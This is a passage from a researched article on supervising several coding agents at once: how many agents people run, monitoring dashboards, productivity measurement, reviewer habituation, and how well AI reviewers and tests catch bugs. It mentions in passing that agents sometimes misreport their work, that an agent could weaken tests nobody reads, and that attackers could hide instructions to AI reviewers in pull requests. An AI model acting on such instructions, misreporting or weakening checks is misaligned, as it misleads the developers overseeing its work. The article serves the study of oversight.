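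Coding agents don't need attention at such regular intervals. Suppose that 12 and 4 minutes are averages and the actual times vary randomly, following the exponential distribution common in simple queueing models. With four agents, each then waits about four minutes on average for the person, even though the person is idle about a fifth of the time. An average of 2.4 agents are working, compared with three under the ideal schedule. Adding a fifth agent raises that to only 2.7 and lengthens the average wait to more than six minutes.

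An agent that has stopped to ask a question loses only time, but one that has gone wrong without noticing keeps building on its mistake. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly toward its target and into a dead end, so its progress looks good until it has to back out. In the API example, an agent renaming functions also looks productive. Its real neglect time depends on how soon someone needs to catch the mistake, so setting it is the same problem as deciding how often to check a single agent.

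The formula also treats every minute of attention as equally good. According to the formula, a user who skims each agent's work for one minute instead of reading it for four could run 13 agents. Olsen and Goodrich want designers to reduce interaction effort without making the work less effective, but a developer who skims may not notice for weeks that the code has gotten worse.

### How many agents people run

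For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Half were PhD interns, and the rest were engineers, researchers and managers. Eight said they most often ran three sessions, and most of the group ran between two and four. The most each person had run at once was usually between three and eight, although one person assigned small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

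They typically started another session while waiting for the first. All 14 said coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that called for an immediate response, and some came back to a session to find the agent had been waiting for an answer. One said reconciling overlapping changes had taken longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

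In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the formula in reverse. They measure how many robots a person can operate and calculate from that how much effort each robot takes. By the same reasoning, someone who can manage at most three agents that each run for 12 minutes spends about six minutes on each.

A person can have more sessions open than agents working. METR, an AI safety research organization, analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff (METR 2026). While at least one session was active, each person averaged between 1.05 and 2.32 main agents working at once. The person with the highest average often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans that let some agents run alone for one to three hours.

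OpenAI has reported larger totals, but they are less informative about supervision because they don't show how much of the work anyone followed. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. That total includes subagents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of Codex work a day. That would take seven or eight agents running throughout an eight-hour day, or two or three running around the clock.

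Agents can also work alone for longer than they could a year ago. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March agents working alone completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed 46%. Longer neglect times should raise fan-out, but agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, and someone had to find out which ones had failed.

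A person can also run more agents by leaving most of the checking to tests, as Carlini did, or to a lead agent. But they may then never learn about the mistakes those checks miss.

### Knowing an agent's status and judging its work

Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot to make several agents easier to follow. Before the work starts, it looks for tasks that change the same file or depend on each other, and proposes an order. It then keeps a summarized log of each session. A dashboard shows which agents are running, which have finished and which need the user.

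The researchers tested ParallelPilot on 16 developers from their company, 15 of whom rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes for each of two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app, and used ParallelPilot for one. Each project had six tickets describing changes to make. The researchers varied the order and which project came with the tool. Without it, developers could still open several GitHub Copilot sessions, plan with the agent and keep notes.

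| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Tracking agents took mental effort (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

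Participants completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot. They completed 36% more tickets overall, but this probably understates the gain, because 14 of the 16 participants finished all six available tickets with the tool.

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Participants' trust in the agents' output and their confidence in delegating didn't improve significantly either. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement, but it did detect a large one in how well participants noticed that an agent needed them. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

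In Olsen and Goodrich's terms, ParallelPilot helps a person choose which agent to attend to and regain some of the context. It does less to help them work out what the agent should do instead. The dashboard can alert the user when an agent finishes, reports an error, asks a question or gets stuck. An agent that is changing an API it should have kept does none of these until it finishes, so the dashboard would list it as running. To recognize the mistake, the user has to look at the changes and know that other programs depend on the old names.

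One interviewee, an engineering manager, supervised agents much like junior colleagues, checking whether their approach made sense as well as whether the work was progressing. A summary written to show progress may not contain enough detail to judge the approach.

An automatic summary can also replace work that helped the user understand the project. Two participants said that checking each session themselves refreshed their memory of it, because they had to reconstruct what the agent had done. Another described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation", and a fourth was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. Long and colleagues didn't test how well participants understood the code. Participants also didn't have to review or merge any changes, so the 63% gain excludes work that would normally follow.

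### Context switching and strain

Before trying ParallelPilot, 14 of the 16 participants said that switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 15 had trouble reconstructing agents' decisions. With the tool, they rated the disruption from switching at 2.69 out of 7, down from 4.50. But each block of work lasted only 20 minutes, short enough to remember most of what happened. Returning to an agent after lunch or the next morning is probably harder.

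*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed a larger group of 203 coding agent users in August and September 2026, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific. Of these, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59% said the same of understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Still, 83% said agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported both a lower workload and high mental demands from at least five of the ten kinds of supervision in the survey.

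These answers are compatible if agents take over a lot of typing and routine work and leave people a smaller amount of checking that requires concentration. One respondent said that moving from writing code to mostly reviewing and editing it changed how fatigue felt over a long week.

Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were also more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (a correlation of 0.34) and that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (0.37). Both correlations are moderate and come from answers to the same survey. The strain of monitoring may reduce satisfaction, but developers who already dislike working with agents may also find monitoring them more tiring.

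The survey can't show how much of the strain comes from running several agents. Its question about tracking changes combined files, sessions and agents, so a person with one agent and a large set of changes could give the same answer as a person with five agents. The researchers didn't compare people who ran different numbers of agents at once.

### Why the gain from parallel work is hard to measure

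If supervising several agents is tiring, developers need to know how much they gain from it. The usual experiment has people do some tasks with AI and others without it, then compares how long each takes, but this comparison is unreliable when tasks overlap.

Suppose a developer needs 50 minutes for each of two tasks without AI, or 100 minutes in total. With two agents running at the same time, each task takes 60 minutes from start to finish, but both are done within the same hour. Time per task rises by 20%, while total time falls by 40%. The developer could try to record only the minutes they spend working on each task, but they would have to track every switch between the two.

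METR encountered this problem when it tried to update an earlier experiment on developer productivity. The first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but the tools have changed so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. Some developers who used agents found it hard to report their time, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was running.

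A bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore lost some of the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

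In the remaining data, the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Becker and colleagues think the true savings were probably larger, but consider the data too unreliable to say by how much.

Surveys about productivity don't need a comparison group working without AI, but the answers may be too optimistic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a person can build a dashboard much faster with an agent without gaining much from having it. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers had overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

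METR's transcript analysis tried to account for parallel work. It divided the time an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, as estimated by a language model, by the time each staff member was active. If someone typed messages in several sessions within the same ten minutes, those minutes counted once. The ratio was about 11.6 for the person who averaged 2.32 agents and about 2.1 for the person who averaged 1.05.

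METR treats these ratios as rough upper limits on the real gain, partly because people use agents for less valuable work they would otherwise skip. The person with the highest ratio also used Claude Code for more than 11 hours a day, so the ratio may reflect other working habits as well as the number of agents. The method can also miss time spent supervising, because it counts only ten-minute periods in which the person typed a message. Half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing adds nothing to the measured time.

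METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design that avoids several of these problems. Each participant had eight hours of active time to speed up the same model-training program, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and overlapping work didn't distort the results because METR measured each person's active time. But the pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how much either helped compared with no AI, or whether running several agents was better than running one.

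Individual productivity also differs from an organization's overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarizes METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Employees with access to the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things over different periods, so they don't prove that the employees were exaggerating, but they do show how little a personal estimate indicates about the overall result. METR also says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

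One of Olsen and Goodrich's methods for finding a person's limit was to add robots until performance stopped improving. Researchers could do the same with coding agents by giving people one, two, four or eight agents and scoring the finished software. The score would have to penalize bad changes that people let through, because otherwise a developer who approved everything could appear to have no limit.

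## Whether human reviewers catch errors in finished work

A developer who lets several agents finish before looking at their work does most of the checking at the end, using a diff, which lists the lines that changed, and usually the agent's own summary. In the API example, the diff shows new function names throughout the project. It doesn't show whether the agent considered keeping the old ones, or whether anybody had told it to.

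A reviewer can ask a colleague about such things and consider how well the colleague knows that part of the code. These cues are weaker or missing when an agent wrote the change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. About 65% initially trusted the AI's pull requests less. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI's change, compared with 19% for a person's. They were also about twice as likely to pause a review of an AI's change because nobody clearly owned it (29% compared with 15%).

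These are reviewers' own descriptions of how they work. Records of their behavior are less reassuring, and one likely reason is how much code they have to review.

### The review queue

If a careful review takes 20 minutes, a reviewer needs 3 hours and 20 minutes a day to check ten changes, and 13 hours and 20 minutes if agents raise the number to forty.

A reviewer who can spare four hours a day gets through 12 of the forty changes. The other 28 wait, so after a five-day week the backlog is 140 changes, more than two further weeks of reviewing. To keep up, the reviewer would have to spend six minutes on each change or leave most of them unread. Even with a second reviewer, each would need 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI avoids the wait by doing most of its human review after merging, but other agents can then build on a mistake before anyone has read it.

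Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found this worry throughout engineering blogs and Reddit threads. They used a language model to sort the claims in a sample of 3,100 documents and built a diagram of 67 cause-and-effect relationships. In the diagram, a heavier load makes people read less deeply, and polished-looking code lowers their guard. The diagram summarizes what practitioners believe, and the researchers offer it as hypotheses for others to test.

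### How many errors reviewers find

Reviewers miss errors even when they have plenty of time. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 changed lines in a small Java game. The changes contained three planted errors. Participants had no time limit and took about 14 minutes on average. Together they found 37 of a possible 84 errors (three for each of the 28 people), or 44%. Only one person noticed the third error.

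People had written that code, and the participants were new to the game. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) looked at established open-source projects instead. Reviewers had caught about half of the human-confirmed bugs in its sample before the change was merged. This isn't a true catch rate, because the researchers sampled caught and missed bugs separately and could not include bugs that nobody has found yet. Human reviewers were better than AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs.

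*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 people accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling the revision as a person's or an AI's work had no statistically supported effect, although Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they treat the two differently.

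### Approval rises with experience

A reviewer who has approved fifty good changes from an agent may read the next one less carefully. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this effect in public GitHub records from January to July 2025. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, 11,429 reviews in total, and put each person's reviews in order.

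| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments attached to particular lines of code fell by 22%. That comparison uses the extremes, however. Between the first and second halves, approval rose by only 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

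The approval figures look low because most reviews in the data contain only comments, and one pull request can get several reviews. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, the approval rate is 33%. If the agent fixes everything after the first comment, the rate is 50%, although the reviewer approved the change in both cases. Some of the rise could therefore come from agents needing fewer rounds of correction.

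Yu, Jia and colleagues consider three other explanations. One is that something else may have changed during those seven months. For each reviewer, they estimated how approval varied with the date and with the number of agent reviews the reviewer had already done. Experience predicted approval for most reviewers, and the date predicted little. But the two are hard to separate because a reviewer's experience grows over time.

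Another possibility is that the changes became easier. The median number of changed lines stayed about the same from month to month, so pull requests weren't shrinking, but the code may have improved.

Finally, general leniency does not seem to explain the rise in approvals of agents' work, because it would also have raised approvals of people's work, which fell. The researchers compared reviews of agents' work with 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' work and 37.8% of people's. By June, the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers were approving agents' work about 10 points more often. This comparison covers reviewers as a group, because only 26 individuals had enough data to be analyzed separately. The mix of work may also have changed. If agents took over the simple tasks, people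 were left with harder ones, which would lower their approval rate.

### Habituation or earned trust

Yu, Jia and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers approve more by reflex as their workload grows. Their main argument against the rival explanation, that reviewers learned which changes deserve trust, is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most. They reason that reviewers who had only learned to trust agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

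However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully people review code. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave none. If the agents' code improved, reviewers who were just as careful as before would approve more of it and comment less.

The time measurements don't settle the question either. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that is probably waiting. The records don't include how long anyone spent reading.

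A follow-up study of the same 400 people slightly weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, again found that approval rose, but describe the effect as small. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments didn't become less technical or less constructive, and their average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last.

Data on later defects would provide a much better test. For each approved change, researchers would need to know whether someone later had to undo or repair it, and how many agent reviews the reviewer had done before approving it. If habituation is the cause, reviewers who have done more agent reviews should let a larger share of faulty changes through. Both papers state that they lack this data.

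Even a count of later defects could mislead. Suppose that 20 of a reviewer's first 100 changes contain a bug and the reviewer catches 10. The agent then improves, so only 10 of the next 100 changes contain a bug, and the reviewer catches 3. The number of missed bugs falls from 10 to 7, which makes it look as if the reviewer was right to trust the agent, but the reviewer's catch rate has dropped from 50% to 30%. Researchers could measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors, as Anthropic did when it tested fatigue with permission prompts.

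The available defect data come from studies with other aims. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the merged pull requests that introduced them. In every quarter, agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to have introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. This somewhat supports the idea that reviewers were right to trust agents more, although the comparison doesn't separate new reviewers from experienced ones. However, *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that for bug fixes by agents, quick merging and high acceptance weren't consistently associated with better code. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a change is good, whatever the reviewer's reason for giving it.

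### More reviews with less discussion

Agarwal and colleagues' own GitHub data seem to contradict the habituation study. The researchers collected the full pull request histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without human review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The share of individual agent pull requests merged without human review fell from over 50% to about 12%, slightly below the rate for people's pull requests.

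Projects that skip some reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of agents' restructuring changes and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide what to review by perceived risk. A bad test can't break the product directly, but developers who run agents unattended depend on tests to catch errors in the rest of the code. If an agent weakens a test and nobody reads the change, later errors may pass unnoticed.

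Half of agents' pull requests (50.2%) received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. Often the only person involved in an agent's pull request is the one who started the agent.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
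| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These figures are averages across projects for the whole period, so they include the early months when many projects reviewed little. The figure for agents depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who started it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. The second reading fits the purpose of review better, because someone who forgot to tell the agent to keep the API may well forget to check that it did.

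Review counts can also include activity that isn't really evaluation. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) classified the comments people left on agents' pull requests. About 28% were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error. These comments may improve the code, but they don't show that anyone assessed the whole change.

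A project can easily end up reviewing more of its changes but reading each one less closely. Suppose it gets 40 agent changes a day and has four hours to review them. If it goes from reviewing 20 changes to reviewing 35, the share without review falls from 50% to 12.5%, close to the drop that Agarwal and colleagues found, but the time for each review falls from 12 minutes to just under 7. A project can require that someone look at each change, but it can't easily control how closely that person reads.

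The two studies also cover different periods. The habituation data end in July 2025, soon after review coverage began to change most sharply, so reviewers may have become more careful since then. Not all the evidence points to shallow review. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers paid closer attention, or just that there were more problems to fix.

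### Remedies for overloaded reviewers

#### Smaller changes

The experiment with the Java game tested this remedy. Half of the participants got the whole change as one pull request, and the other half got it as two, one for the restructuring and one for the new feature. Splitting the change reduced false alarms from six to one, but it didn't help people find more errors. The group with the split version found 17 and the group with the combined version found 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups took about the same time.

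The change was 100 lines long, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people review an agent's change of 2,000 lines. Yang, He and colleagues found that AI reviewers miss more bugs in larger changes, and the same may be true of people. But even if the larger change is split into twenty parts, someone still has to read all 2,000 lines.

GitLab also recommends small changes and advises developers to separate mechanical edits from those that alter what the program does, but it gives no test results to support this advice. In the API example, separating the edits would put the renamed functions in their own pull request, which a reviewer could reject without losing the rest of the work.

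#### Review depth matched to risk

In the queue example, suppose eight of the forty changes are risky. Spending 20 minutes on each of these and two and a half minutes on each of the others takes four hours in total.

Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, built a tool that shows reviewers how often the files in a change have had bugs and how experienced the change's author is. The 26 people who used it found an average of 30% of the known defects, compared with 12% for the 22 who didn't. People had written the code in this study. When an agent writes the code, the author's experience means less, but a file's history of bugs is just as informative.

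This experiment shows that information about risk can help a reviewer, but it doesn't show what happens when low-risk changes get only a glance. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) proposes a full workflow of this kind for code from language models. Rahman and colleagues report that its designers developed it with 17 practitioners and then surveyed 43. Consulting and surveying developers can show whether they like the workflow, but not whether it helps them catch more errors.

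The outcome also depends on sorting the changes correctly. The API change is a rename, which looks like routine tidying, so it could easily end up among the changes that get two and a half minutes of review. A rule requiring full review of every change to a public function would prevent this, but someone would have to think of that rule beforehand.

#### A record of the agent's decisions

A record of the agent's work could include some of what the diff leaves out, such as the instructions the agent received, the alternatives it rejected and the checks it ran. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools show where code came from and distinguish an agent's claims from evidence that a person has checked. Their survey supports the need for such tools but didn't test whether they work. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed about whether seeing the history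 of someone's work with an AI would change how they reviewed the code.

Reading forty records at three minutes each would take two of the reviewer's four hours. Records can also be wrong, since agents sometimes misreport their own work. Even an accurate record could make a reviewer too trusting. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A short list of decisions that the reviewer can check against the diff is probably safer than a long explanation. An entry such as "Renamed 14 public functions" takes seconds to confirm and gives the reviewer a specific decision to object to.

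#### Changes to who reviews

Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers changes in their approval rate alongside later defects. They did not test these measures. The last one would at least make teams collect the defect data that the study lacked. *The End of Code Review* (2026) instead proposes giving reviews to independent agents and calling in a person only for uncertain or risky changes.

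## Whether automatic checks can replace human review

People miss many errors when they review finished code, and they may read less carefully as agents send them more. *The End of Code Review* concludes that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. Its criticism of human review is better supported than its claim that agents can replace human reviewers.

### The argument for ending compulsory review

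Earlier research identified four purposes of code review: finding defects, keeping style consistent, spreading knowledge within the team, and keeping the team aware of how the software is changing. *The End of Code Review* argues that agents can serve all four at lower cost. A person usually reads only the diff, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of every function involved. It can fix a problem and run the tests instead of leaving a comment, and it doesn't get tired. It can also spread knowledge by writing an explanation of any change for anyone who asks.

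The paper also argues that having agents write code and people review it combines the disadvantages of both. The code looks plausible, the tests pass and careful reading is hard work, so the reviewer approves it. The organization then believes somebody has checked the code. Meanwhile, the review queue grows, although developers at large organizations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review.

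A named person would still have to approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which someone is legally responsible. An agent's approval would be enough for most features, bug fixes and refactoring.

The paper synthesizes earlier work and presents no new experiment. Its point about the queue hardly needs one, because unreviewed work must pile up once agents write more than people can read. Its point about careless approval is consistent with the rise in approval rates among experienced reviewers, though that rise could have other explanations. The claim that agents review as well as people has much weaker support. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, where an agent fixes a bug that somebody has already described, whereas a reviewer has to notice a bug that nobody has reported. The paper shows that agents can write explanations, but not that developers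 learn from them. It also asserts that the burden of human review now outweighs the benefit, without calculating either.

### Why merge rates don't settle it

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer direct evidence against replacing human review with automatic checks. The researchers studied 3,109 pull requests from coding agents. Developers merged 45% of the 281 that drew comments only from review bots and 68% of the 1,176 that drew comments only from people. The researchers conclude that review agents should assist people rather than replace them.

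A merge rate doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer finds. Suppose 30 of 100 pull requests contain a serious bug. A reviewer who approves everything has a merge rate of 100% and catches none of the bugs. If another reviewer catches all 30 and colleagues then abandon those changes, that reviewer's merge rate is 70%.

The bots in this study couldn't approve or reject anything, so a person always made the final decision. If no person had commented, perhaps nobody cared much about the change, and it would have stalled whatever the bot wrote. About 20% of the bot-only pull requests were still open, twice the share in the human-only group. The comparison also leaves out every pull request that a reviewer had formally approved or asked to have revised. Only people did that, so the clearest human verdicts are missing from the data.

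Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for the low merge rate. In 60% of the 98 bot-only pull requests that developers closed without merging, they found that at most 30% of the comments concerned a significant problem. They didn't make the same count for the merged pull requests, whose comments may have been equally noisy. The most common bot among the 98 was a GitHub security scanner, not a coding agent asked to review the whole change.

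### How many bugs review agents find

A better test is to give an agent a code change with a known bug and check whether the agent finds it. Yang, He and colleagues did this with 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, counting a bug as found if it was among the agent's first five comments. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 per change. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%.

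Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the changes were merged. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the half they had missed, so people and the agent together would have caught about 82%. That total assumes the agent's comments don't affect what a person notices. Yang, He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems, but didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save time.

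The agents' results were up to 25.5% lower on two large company codebases. A reviewer could recognize only 23% of the bugs in those codebases from the diff alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Recognizing the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs.

Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in just 8% of their steps. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was meant to do, and the models treated this as proof that the code did it. An attacker could exploit the same tendency by hiding instructions to the reviewer in a pull request. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges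 that there is no complete defense against this.

Detection rates were lower in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), where the best systems found about a third of 174 known defects in Python projects. The models were older, and their instructions focused on the diff. GPT-5 mini found about 34% of the defects there and 44% on Yang, He and colleagues' benchmark, where it could explore the project.

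Pereira and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist. Language models judged 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8% of the known defects. Some of the comments judged useful may have been about other real bugs, since the benchmark labels only one bug per change. Even so, a team that judged the product by how sensible its comments sounded would badly overestimate how well it protects against the bugs that mattered later.

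Both groups of researchers want people to keep the final decision on important changes. Yang, He and colleagues would let agents write and review code without supervision only when a change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. That is a much smaller category than the routine features and bug fixes covered in *The End of Code Review*. The results from Yang, He and colleagues also show how quickly this limit can change, since the best agent's catch rate rose by 24 percentage points in five months.

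### Blind spots that reviewers share

*The End of Code Review* proposes to reduce missed defects by having several agents review each change and requiring all of them to agree before it goes through. This works well if the agents miss different things, but if they all miss the same bug, they will approve the change anyway.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share b of all faults is invisible to a model however often it looks, and that each pass misses a share r of the remaining faults at random. After m passes, the share of faults that nobody has found is

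b + (1 − b)·r^m

In an invented example, an automatic check can never catch 20% of faults (b = 0.2), and each pass misses 25% of the rest (r = 0.25). One pass therefore misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40% of all faults. Two passes miss 25% and three miss about 21%, but no number of passes gets below 20%. Someone who knew only the 40% figure and assumed that the passes were independent would expect three passes to miss 0.4³, or 6.4%.

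Yang, He and colleagues found the same pattern. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 41% of the bugs, counting up to ten comments. When another agent combined three such reviews, the result missed 36%. Combining five missed 35%, at more than five times the cost of one review. If each review's misses had been independent of the others', five reviews would have missed only about 1%. The combining agent may have thrown out some correct findings, so the blind spot could be smaller than 35%, but repeating the review clearly did not remove it.

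#### A second model

A different model might catch errors that the first one misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. When the same model did both reviews, 52% of the errors found by either review were found by both, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did them.

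However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer, not a different one. In Yang, He and colleagues' experiment, reviews by three different models together missed slightly more bugs than three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol together.

The formula also leaves out the harm a reviewer can do. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another revise them without running the code.

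| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three that had failed and broke 13 that had worked. Claude's review of its own work fixed three and broke three. Both models improved GPT-5.5's drafts, which had more faults. Review can therefore help even when a model checks its own work, but a reviewer that rewrites good code may do more damage than one that misses a bug. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models both reject correct code and accept faulty code when judging it against written requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make them criticize correct code more often.

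#### Knowledge that isn't in the code

Reviewers miss some faults because they don't know a relevant fact. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted bugs in short functions and asked AI reviewers to find them without saying what the functions were supposed to do. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, every time. It did much worse on rules that only specialists know. One function accepted codes for the external cause of an injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which medical coding guidelines forbid. Four review tools, running models from three companies, reviewed that function five times each and never found the error.

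In another function, Zietsman had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude marked the swapped figures correct in all five reviews, while Gemini caught the swap every time. A second model would have helped here, but in the medical case only someone who knew the rule, or a document that contained it, could have helped.

Zietsman's experiments are tiny and use bugs chosen to make the point, but the medical example resembles a common situation. In the API example, the agents can read the whole project and still not know that a customer's program calls the old function names, and adding more agents that read the same files won't help. Somebody has to supply that fact, preferably in a form that a computer can check.

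### Tests, reference programs and proofs

Automatic checks caught every bug that Zietsman planted. The checks were short scenarios, each with an expected result. Zietsman wrote them knowing exactly where the bugs were, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how many bugs such scenarios would catch in real projects. It does show that a check containing the missing fact can catch a bug that repeated review misses.

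How much a check can establish depends on its kind. Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a customer's invoices by date.

When a function takes a list of invoices, a test runs it on one particular list and compares the result with the right answer. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the function works on any other list. Ten invoices with different dates can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, and a developer might test five of them. The developer might also forget to test an empty list or two invoices with the same date. If the agent writes both the function and the tests, it may make the same wrong assumption in both.

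A reference program produces the expected answers automatically, so nobody has to work them out by hand. If the company's old software already sorts invoices, the agent can run the old and new versions on a million random lists and look for differences. This covers far more cases, but still only those the agent tries. It also relies on the old program being correct. If the old version reads 03/04 as March 4 when the customer meant April 3, the new version will match only if it copies the mistake. And the comparison can't test features that the old program lacks.

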